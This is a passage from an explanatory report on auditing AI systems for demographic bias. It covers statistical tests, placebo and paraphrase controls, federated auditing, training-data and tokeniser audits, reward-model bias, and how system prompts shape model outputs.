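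The four-fifths rule can pass a system with a large gap between groups and fail one with a small gap. A system that selects 99 percent of one group and 80 percent of another passes with a ratio of 0.81, even though it rejects the second group at 20 times the rate of the first. A system that selects 2 percent of one group and 1.5 percent of another fails, although the gap is only half a percentage point. The rule also doesn't account for chance. A model that decided by coin toss on 20 résumés from each group would fail almost half the time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tested AI agents on 24 invented profiles, warns that the rule "fires readily" on small samples; one of its 34 ratios fell below 0.8. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant.

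A ratio that suggests discrimination may be caused by the test's design. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models had to pick one of two résumés and overwhelmingly picked whichever came first. This produced a ratio of 0.39, which looked like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when the models were allowed to declare a tie.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the paired résumé test with 24,024 pairs for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected only the applicant with a distinctively white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a distinctively Black name in 443. The gap is only 2.1 percentage points, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it across so many pairs. An audit of 400 pairs with the same proportions would have found about 16 against 7, for a p-value of about 0.09. Every newer model showed either no significant gap or a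 gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names.

### Sending the same name twice

A placebo check measures how decisions change by chance. The auditor sends each résumé twice as Emma and counts the decisions that differ. Suppose that 56 do, 29 of them from yes to no and 27 from no to yes. Changing the name to Amina altered 60 decisions, so the flip rate (the share of decisions that change) is barely higher. But those 60 split 40 to 20, much less evenly than the placebo's 56. That imbalance is the evidence of a group gap here, and the flip rate alone does not show it.

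Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general rule. Let p be the probability that the model selects a given résumé as Emma, and q the probability that it selects the same résumé as Amina. Sending it twice as Emma gives two different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), and twice as Amina with probability 2q(1 − q). Sending it once under each name gives different decisions with probability

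½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The flip rate is the average of the two placebo rates plus the square of the name's effect. A name that lowers the chance of selection by 10 points therefore raises the flip rate by only one point, so a flip rate no higher than the placebo's does not prove fairness. McNemar's test is better at detecting a name's effect because it compares the number of flips in each direction, but it can miss a name that helps with some jobs and hurts equally with others. Finding such effects requires running each résumé several times under each name.

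The placebo rate can be substantial. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patient cases, unchanged, through a clinical AI agent ten times each. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7 percent of decisions. The rate was 2.2 percent for whether to send a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, on which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The flip rates in the call-centre test also fall within that range, though that test used different models and tasks.

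Rerunning unchanged prompts as a placebo can also support a finding. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), attempts to influence models' choices in triage dilemmas shifted the results by 15 points on average, while the reruns shifted them by about one.

Changing a name or pronoun also changes the text, and models may react to any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore use a paraphrase as a control, altering about as much text as the change under test. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model changed 14.9 percent of its answers, compared with 14.1 percent when they only reworded a sentence. They then rechecked an earlier study of how patients' gender and style of writing affect medical advice, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond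 that of paraphrasing. They still found clear gender bias with this method when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

Resending the identical message measures only run-to-run variation, while sending a paraphrase also captures sensitivity to wording. Auditors should do both if they have the resources.

### Differences in spread and in whole texts

A test of averages cannot detect a gap in consistency, such as when Emma always gets a €10 voucher and Amina has an even chance of €20 or nothing. An equal-variance test might, and *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) uses one to compare people's legal judgments with those of models. Pooling the scores of all requests would mix inconsistency with differences in what the requests deserve, so the auditor should run each request at least twice under each name and compare the variances request by request. For yes-or-no scores,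 the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, so a gap in averages usually creates a gap in variance as well.

Other tests compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* also uses, compares the share of each group's results at or below each value and takes the largest difference. Half of Amina's vouchers are at or below €5 and none of Emma's are, so the difference is 0.5. Earth mover's distance, which Occhipinti and colleagues use for ratings, measures how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each of Amina's vouchers would have to move by €10, so the distance is €10.

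The auditor can run a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce such a distance. A computer goes through the requests, randomly swapping the labels "Emma" and "Amina" or leaving them alone, and then recalculates the distance. It repeats this several thousand times, and the auditor counts how often the shuffled labels give a distance at least as large as the real one. If the name made no difference, the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones.

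Text has to be converted into numbers before it can be tested statistically. One approach turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) measures the distance between embeddings of AI feedback on original essays and on versions with changed gender cues, then applies a permutation test. *AgentProv* (2026) uses maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two whole collections of outputs. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This sensitivity can be a drawback, because with enough data even a harmless difference becomes statistically significant. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) addresses this by testing whether a difference is larger than irrelevant rewordings of the question would cause.

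Embeddings can miss a one-sentence difference that matters between two otherwise similar answers. In *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare answers claim by claim. Suppose Jack and Jackie ask for career advice and get answers that agree on nine points, but Jack's ends with "ask for a raise" and Jackie's with "wait a year". Their method, FiSCo, splits both answers into claims, checks whether the other answer supports each one, and scores the pair by the share of supported claims. It then compares the similarity of answers across the two groups with the similarity within each group. If Jack's answers resemble Jackie's as much as they resemble other men's, the names made no measurable difference.

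FiSCo tests significance with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. The test does assume that the similarity scores are independent, but many of them share an answer. Ten answers per group yield 100 comparisons across groups and 90 within them, all drawn from just 20 answers, so the p-values may well be too small. A permutation test that shuffles whole answers between the groups would be safer. None of these distances shows which group got the worse advice, so someone still has to read the answers or score them against a definition of "worse".

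### Many comparisons and small groups

If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a system with no gaps, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The invented résumé result, with a p-value of 0.01, would be significant on its own but not if it were one of ten pairs of names tested, where the threshold is 0.005. When Gao and colleagues applied this correction across their 14 models, two of the smaller gaps in favour of Black names were no longer significant.

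Holm's method gives the same protection but tends to miss fewer real gaps. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings. These corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies its corrections to all the comparisons made, not just the ones a user might want to report.

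Whether a gap counts as significant also depends on which tests the auditor corrects together. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave patient cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying only the patient's race and sex. Of 1,386 comparisons with a white man, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over the whole study. Correcting only within families of seven comparisons left six significant results, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids than the white man. Someone choosing a single configuration might reasonably care about the second analysis, so the choice between the two analyses belongs in the measurement specification.

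If a system favours Black women by six points and disfavours Black men by six, an audit of race alone may find nothing. Combining categories quickly multiplies the groups, since four races and two sexes make eight, and three age bands make 24. An auditor can write enough requests for every group in a paired test, but in records of real users the smallest groups soon have too few people. A rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 cases and 22 points with 20. Below a certain size, no result can be significant. If only four paired decisions differ, the smallest possible p-value from McNemar's exact test is 0.125, even when all four go against the same group. Young and Matthews had this problem with a set of six cases, where the smallest possible p-value was 0.031, too large to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons.

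An audit also needs more than one name for each group. Gemma 3, one of the models Young and Matthews tested, rated other patients' pain an average of 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit with Greg as its only white man could have mistaken an effect of his particular name for an effect of race. Testing more cases under the same name would only have made that conclusion look more certain.

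### When no gap appears

A test that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. In an equivalence test, the auditor first states the largest acceptable gap, called the margin, and declares the groups equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. This requires the 90 percent confidence interval to lie entirely within the margin. For the 400 résumés, that interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.2 points. With a margin of 10 points, the two names are equivalent, even though the gap is also significantly different from zero. They would not be equivalent with a margin of 5 points, because the interval extends beyond it.

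Young and Matthews found that every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point. That is half of what doctors regard as an important change for a patient in chronic pain, but Young and Matthews acknowledge that it is generous for a test of bias. They also tried stricter margins, and on the 50 cases that clinicians had written, 237 of 238 differences still fell within a quarter of a point. Their first study, which used four models and six cases, found no significant difference in opioid prescribing, but the data could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. Describing both results as "no bias found" would hide how much weaker the evidence on prescribing is.

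An auditor can also report the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that the test would probably have found. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of finding it, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error in the first row of the table above is 4.7 points, so the minimum detectable difference is about 13 points, and a test that found no significant gap would be weak evidence against a true gap of 5 points.

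### Test cases that do not match real users

Confidence intervals account only for the random variation that comes from sampling requests from the auditor's own pool. If that pool consists of tidy English templates and a shop's customers write hurried messages in three languages, adding another thousand templates will narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong for those customers. The auditor can reweight a pool that has the right kinds of request in the wrong proportions, but reweighting cannot make up for kinds that are missing. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that a test that explicitly states a patient's race does not show how a model responds to a name or a postcode.

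Realistic requests are often private and scattered among hospitals, employers and charities, each with a small and lopsided collection. In October 2026, *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* proposed AUDITOPUS, a method that lets such organisations pool their results without showing each other the requests. It measures demographic parity for a model that gives yes-or-no answers. Each auditor shares how many requests it sent for each of two groups and how many of each received a yes. Adding up these counts gives the same gap that a single auditor with all the requests would find. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps would not, because an auditor with 5 cases from one group would count as much as one with 5,000.

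An auditor secretly working for the AI company can invent its counts. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of 23 points, two dishonest auditors were enough to bring the estimated gap within 5 points of zero, a range the researchers count as fair. Discarding unusual reports does not solve this problem, because reports from an honest auditor with unusual clients look just as unusual.

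AUDITOPUS compares each auditor's reports with its earlier ones. The audit runs in rounds, with 300 requests per auditor in each. An honest auditor draws at random from the same collection every time, so its group shares and rates of yes answers stay fairly steady. A dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's. For each new report, the method measures how many standard deviations each of these figures is from the same auditor's earlier ones. The report gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)², where S is the largest deviation, capped at 8. A deviation of 1 cuts the weight to 1/4, and a deviation of 8 cuts it to 1/81.

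The researchers tested this on a small Llama model that guessed occupations from biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones:

| True gap | Average error without defence | Average error with AUDITOPUS | Wrongly passed as fair, without and with AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2 points | 26.7 points | 6.0 points | 95% and 0% |
| 14.8 points | 14.4 points | 3.4 points | 97% and 0% |
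| 6.3 points | 6.2 points | 0.6 points | 100% and 9% |

Across the three cases, the average error fell from 15.8 points to 3.4. Taking the median of the auditors' rates left an error of 13.5 points. The verdict was hardest to protect when the gap was smallest, because an error of 1.3 points was then enough to change it from "unfair" to "fair". With 19 dishonest auditors, the model passed in 20 percent of the runs with that gap.

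These results depend on strong assumptions. The honest auditors' requests must together represent the real users, the company must answer auditors as it answers everyone else, and the dishonest auditors must not coordinate. The simulated attackers also change their figures from round to round, which is what the defence is designed to detect. The researchers argue that an attacker who told the same lie every time could no longer cancel the honest results. But a company that already knows roughly how large its gap is could choose a suitable lie at the start and stick to it.

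Pooling also does not make the requests alike. In the case with the largest gap, the model labelled 30.0 percent of the women's biographies and 2.8 percent of the men's as those of nurses. More women than men work as nurses, so a perfectly accurate model would also show a gap. Auditors can extend the method to compare only actual nurses if they know each person's true occupation.

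## What audits of training data and the trained model can show

A statistically solid gap between Emma and Amina does not show where it began. The model may have learned it from its training data, or the developer may have added to it in later training. Auditors can examine both stages before anyone builds a product on the model.

Developers train a language model in two main steps. In pre-training, they first train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, to produce a base model. In post-training, they then teach the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) calls tests between pre-training and release "model audits", and tests of the products that companies build on the model "application audits".

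### Who and what is in the data

Dataset auditors count how often each group appears, how much text there is in each language or dialect, and which words are associated with which people. They have long audited two public collections, C4 (a cleaned copy of web text) and LAION (a family of image collections with captions from the web). In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that cleaning C4 had removed a disproportionate amount of African American English. In 2023, Abeba Birhane and colleagues found hateful text in LAION's captions.

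*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covers all of one LAION collection, about 400 million images. A program first marked every person it could find. Three AI models then labelled a sample of them by perceived gender and by perceived race or ethnicity. The researchers trained a classifier on the cases where the models agreed, then used it to label nearly 200 million people. It labelled 42 percent as men and 35 percent as women. It labelled 28 percent as White, about four times the share labelled as Black, the next largest group. It could not assign a race to more than half of the people.

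The researchers also picked out captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and checked who appeared in the pictures. Compared with their share of the whole collection, Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often, Black people 51 percent more often and white people 22 percent less often. The pictures may show suspects, victims or actors, and the count does not distinguish between them.

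Race labels are inconsistent even when people assign them. In a sample of 648 images, agreement between the classifier and the human annotators was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the two human annotators was only 0.65.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to search 12 mostly English text collections for African American English, which they call African American Language. The classifier identified 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in each collection, apart from one restricted to educational material. Native speakers then checked a sample from one of the collections, C4. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts that the classifier had identified with 50 to 60 percent confidence, but in only 23 percent of those identified with more than 90 percent confidence. Many of the wrongly identified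 texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

The annotators thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts with genuine features of the dialect probably did not come from a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12 percent of the documents that the classifier had picked from C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people make everyday requests.

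### What filters remove

Before training, developers discard duplicates, spam, abuse and text they consider low-quality. The simplest filter is a list of blocked words. C4 exists in versions with and without this filter. Filtering reduced the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, and the number that the classifier labeled as African American English from about 447,000 to about 281,000. The list therefore removed 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those labeled as African American English. The 37 percent figure is rough because the classifier was often wrong.

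Deas and colleagues report that the list also removed many texts that the annotators considered offensive or stereotyped, as its makers wanted. The annotators still judged 29 percent of the remaining dialect texts inappropriate for a model to produce, though they agreed very little on this question.

Many newer filters are models that score each document. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on equal numbers of web texts in African American English and in mainstream white English, and 13 were more likely to discard the African American English. A common design gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and newspapers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that the filter behind GPT-3 favoured writers from cities and from areas with better education and more expensive homes. But resemblance to Wikipedia cannot fully explain why filters discard more African American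 English, because two of the three that did not disfavour it used Wikipedia as a model of good text.

Developers hardly filter the training text in some languages. According to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), the developers of the open Swiss model Apertus filtered toxic text in nine languages and left data unfiltered in languages with little text online. They also selected the best third of documents in the larger languages, but a random third in the rest. This keeps scarce text that a crude filter might have thrown away, but it gives speakers of smaller languages a model trained on less carefully chosen text in their language.

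Developers of image generators often filter pictures with a model that scores how attractive they are. An auditor might test such a model by altering a person's appearance in a picture. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) reports that simple tests with synthetic images got the direction and size of the models' bias wrong. A filter audit should therefore include real pictures from the collection the developer intends to filter.

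### Why some languages need more tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these tokens. To build one, developers usually start with very small units and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, "delivery" soon becomes a single token, while a word with the same meaning in a rarer language may stay in several pieces. In the worst case, the tokeniser splits text into bytes, the units in which computers store it, and a single Burmese letter takes three of them. Rules for splitting text before merging can also suit some scripts better than others.

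Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, cite two measurements from 2023. In one, the same content could take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. In the other, some languages needed about five times as many. These figures depend on the tokeniser, so an auditor should repeat the count with the audited model's own tokeniser. This is among the easiest tests in an audit. The auditor takes passages that exist in two languages, counts the tokens in each version and divides one total by the other.

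If Amina's complaint in Arabic took three times as many tokens as Emma's in English, the shop would pay three times as much to process it, and a memory with a fixed number of tokens would hold only a third as much of her history. Subasi and Chudziak found that a fixed text limit in a video moderation system cut off more of the Vietnamese clips than of the English ones. A high token count alone does not prove that the answers are worse, so an auditor would also need to test the answers.

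### Tracing an answer back to its data

If a chatbot produces an insulting line about customers from one country, an auditor with the training data can look for its source. The best-known public tool for this is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for a family of models with published training data. That data contains 4.6 trillion tokens, too many to read through for every question. The tool therefore uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This groups all occurrences of a phrase together, so the program can find them the way a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

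For each position in the chatbot's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also appears word for word in the training data. It drops passages that lie inside longer ones and keeps those with the least common wording. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match in the training data as the cause of an output. A model may have learned an insulting line from many differently worded passages, none of which the search finds. In a test on program code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables alone broke long matches into fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first.

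Word-for-word matches may also miss the decision in a model's answer, which is the part that matters most in an audit of refunds. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgments and found 86 percent of the matched text in the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent in the decision. Few matches are to be expected in the decision because it is short.

Influence functions come closer to measuring cause by estimating how an output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. The estimates also need checking, ideally by retraining a model on altered data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time for such a check. Different methods can also identify different documents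 as influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim, a form of d-hacking applied to training data.

### How well data predicts outputs

Girrbach and colleagues compared their counts with the behaviour of CLIP, which matches images with text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the images whose captions used the word, then measured how strongly the models linked that word with women. In a linear fit, the share of women in the data accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation between categories in CLIP and about 64 percent in Stable Diffusion.

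This is strong evidence that gender associations in the data carry over to the model, but the study did not test whether changing the data changes the output. The versions of Stable Diffusion it tested were also trained on a larger LAION collection, which the researchers assumed to be similar. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who were not white.

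A model's output can also differ from its training data even when the fit is good. Suppose that women make up 40, 30 and 20 percent of the training images for three jobs, and 20, 10 and 0 percent of the generated ones. The fit is perfect, but the share of women is 20 percentage points lower in every job. Researchers call this kind of exaggeration bias amplification.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images of an occupation and T the percentage in the training images, then

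amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women appeared in 25 percent of the training images of engineers but only 10 percent of the generated ones. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. Across all occupations, the average amplification was 12.57 points.

The researchers then noticed that they were comparing different kinds of text. Their prompts were short and never mentioned gender, as in "a photo of the face of an engineer". Many training captions did mention it, especially when the person was unusual for the job. Of the captions for female mechanics, 68 percent contained a gender word, compared with 30 percent of those for male mechanics. Among captions of engineers without gender words, only 10 percent of the images showed women, the same as in the generated images. The more closely the researchers matched captions and prompts,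 the less amplification they found:

| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Short, without gender | 12.57 points |
| Only those without gender words | Short, without gender | 8.66 points |
| Only those worded most like the prompts | Short, without gender | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions together | Short, without gender | 4.35 points |
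| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |
| Only those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch. The 0.68 figure makes the model look better than it should, because a caption that mentions a woman almost always produces a picture of one, so the 2.05 points for captions without gender words are more informative. Even the best match between captions and short prompts left 4.35 points unexplained.

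This changes the likely remedy, though it doesn't help a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. If the model mostly reproduces what it learned from captions without gender words, a developer could rewrite the captions to resemble real requests, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is now old, but the same mismatch can distort any comparison between a training collection and a model's outputs.

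There is also evidence that a model's associations can differ from those in its training data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined a model that fills in missing words in hospital notes. It found 32 significant associations between words and patient groups. Of these, 21 ran against the pattern in the notes, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. The paper concludes that most of the bias arose in the model. But ClinicalBERT was built from a model already trained on other text, so some of the associations could come from that text.

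Outsiders cannot make such comparisons for most commercial models because the training data is secret, but they can still document a skew in the outputs. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that the image generator Kolors under-represented women in a way that English prompts alone did not reveal, but could not link this to any decision in training.

The most direct test is to change the training data and measure the outputs again. Kondapally and colleagues did this on a small scale with the paired tweets from their dialect study. To close the gap in ratings between the tweets in each pair, they trained a small Llama model further to give both tweets the rating it had originally given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for only six of the twelve traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for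 eight.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show what that step changed. The clearest results concern dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted an old experiment in which listeners judge the speakers in two recordings, not knowing that both are the same person using different dialects. They gave language models prompts that never mentioned race but contained tweets in either African American English or standard American English, with openings such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They compared how likely each model was to describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

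Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 favoured words such as "brilliant" and "passionate". When given only text in African American English, it favoured "lazy" and "aggressive". The researchers call the stereotypes in the direct answers overt and those triggered by dialect covert. In hypothetical trials where a short text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 69 percent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62 percent when it was in standard English.

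To see what post-training had done, they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor, which OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. They scored the adjectives from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive:

| What the model responded to | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, while the covert ones showed no significant change. The comparison rests on few data points, so it could have missed a modest improvement. OpenAI also changed other parts of the training between the two models, so it is hard to attribute the results to human feedback alone. Still, the results show that a test with direct questions about race can show a large improvement while dialect continues to trigger the old stereotypes. Larger models understood the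 dialect better and had weaker overt stereotypes, but their covert ones were stronger.

Kondapally and colleagues found that three later models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, still have the covert bias. They also tested overt bias by naming the dialect in the prompt. This increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the models compared two tweets side by side, but reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated tweets one at a time. Kondapally and colleagues present the increase as contrary to earlier work, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a group of people rather than the dialect of a text. Training could stop a model from insulting a group of people without removing its bias against the way they write.

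### What reward models favour

In one common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Any unevenness in those scores can spread to everything the language model writes.

Mire and colleagues audited 17 reward models and found lower accuracy on African American English, with a statistically significant drop for 12 of them. They relied mainly on software to translate answers into the dialect. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave the number. When the same exchange was in the dialect, it scored the answer with the number higher.

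Another of their tests compared reward models' scores for the same text in mainstream English and African American English, and the results depended heavily on the choice of texts. With translations by software, all 17 models favoured mainstream English. With pairs written by people, six favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant difference. The software's translations may have sounded odd, since speakers of the dialect had rated one set of its rules at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human texts were mostly tweets, whereas reward models normally score answers to questions. The results from the software translations alone don't show that every reward model penalises the dialect as people write it.

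Reward models can also represent some people's opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' preferences on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Instructing the models to take a particular group's view did not fix this.

The base model may be part of the explanation. A reward model usually starts as a language model, which the developer then trains on people's choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt was to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "love". A Llama-based one, from the same developer and trained on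 the same preference data, scored "freedom" highest. Across 54 such prompts, the Llama group tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma group to words about relationships. The researchers found the same split in the original Llama and Gemma models. They then trained their own reward models from each, with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted through training.

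### Whether a gap survives further training

The values in that study are not group gaps, but the mathematics that Christian and colleagues use suggests how a group gap could survive as well. In the ideal case, training with a reward model turns the base model's probability of giving answer y to request x into

P_new(y | x) = P_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here r is the reward, β sets how strongly it counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers a and b, this means

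new odds = old odds × exp(β · [r(x, a) − r(x, b)]).

Suppose the base model gives Emma a warm reply three times as often as a curt one, but gives Amina warm and curt replies equally often. If the reward model rewards warmth equally for both women, training might multiply each woman's odds of a warm reply by four. Emma's odds would rise to 12 to 1 and Amina's to 4 to 1, so warm replies would go from 75 to 92 percent for Emma and from 50 to 80 percent for Amina. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 12, but Emma's odds would still be three times Amina's. To remove the difference, the reward model would have to reward warmth more strongly for Amina than for Emma. If it rewarded warmth less for Amina, the gap could grow.

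Real training only approximates this formula, and the evidence on whether a base model's traits survive it is mixed. The covert dialect stereotypes in GPT-3.5 and the inherited values of the reward models suggest that such traits can persist through a good deal of training. But the overt stereotypes in GPT-3.5 changed from negative to positive. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, newer models no longer favoured white names as GPT-3.5-turbo had, though that study did not follow one base model through its training.

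A developer can therefore use an audit of the base model to learn which gaps to look for later, but not to predict how large they will be. The same applies if a deployer trains the model further. If the shop fine-tuned its chatbot on old complaints, in which staff may have been more generous to some customers than to others, the developer's earlier results would no longer describe the model that Emma and Amina use.

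### What access to the weights adds

An auditor who has the model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In probing, the auditor trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the user or the text from the activations alone. If a probe can recover a customer's dialect, the model has represented the dialect in some form, but this does not show that the model uses it. Subasi and Chudziak found that a probe could detect the language of a video clip in their moderation system, and for this reason they claim only that the system represents the language.

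Changing the activations gives better evidence of cause. In causal tracing, the auditor scrambles part of the input and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer (one stage of the model's calculation) brings back the biased answer, that layer probably helps produce it. *BiasEdit* (2025) used tracing on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found strong gender and race associations in its early layers.

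*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied tracing to six larger open models. When a text began in African American English, the models still preferred to continue it in standard English. Double negatives, such as "ain't nobody", were among the strongest triggers of this switch. The researchers used tracing to choose layers, then steered the models by pushing the activations in those layers toward the dialect as the models ran. Steering improved the match with the dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included special prompts and fine-tuning. The models remained largely fluent in standard English.

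That experiment shows that the activations affect which dialect the model writes, but it doesn't settle which one it should write. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A customer may want the shop's chatbot to understand her dialect without imitating it, but such a reply would fail if it were scored on matching her dialect.

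These methods also require the model's weights, so they won't work on the model the shop rents. Even a full study of the weights would leave out the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the filters, any of which can make Amina's answer worse than Emma's.

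## Components added by the deployer, and finding where a difference enters

Amina and Emma use the model through the shop's other components, which change what the model reads and what customers see. Each component can create, enlarge or hide a gap between groups. A search that finds the right policy page for English complaints but misses it for Arabic ones creates a gap that the model alone would not have. If the model is slightly more likely to read one dialect as rude, a system prompt that reserves vouchers for polite customers can enlarge the gap, because speakers of that dialect will miss out on vouchers more often. A filter that replaces insulting replies with a stock sentence can hide a gap from an auditor who scores only the replies that customers see.

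### System prompts

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters where a model learns who the user is. A deployer can describe the user in the system prompt to tailor answers to an audience, and users can describe themselves in their messages. The study covered six commercial models from 2024, a large one and a cheaper one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used 50 demographic descriptors, such as socialist, Christian and deaf, based mostly on categories that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

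Each model wrote 200 words about every one of the 50 groups, once for each kind of user. A classifier scored how negative each text was, from 0 to 1. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest, then averaged these ranges over all the groups. A large average means that a model's description of a group depends heavily on who is reading it. The table shows how much larger the average was when the system prompt named the user's group than when the user did:

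| Developer | Cheaper model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of protecting an unequal status quo when the system prompt described the user as a socialist, and of lacking courage when it described the user as a nationalist. When users gave either identity in a message instead, the model's descriptions of centrists were neutral and nearly the same.

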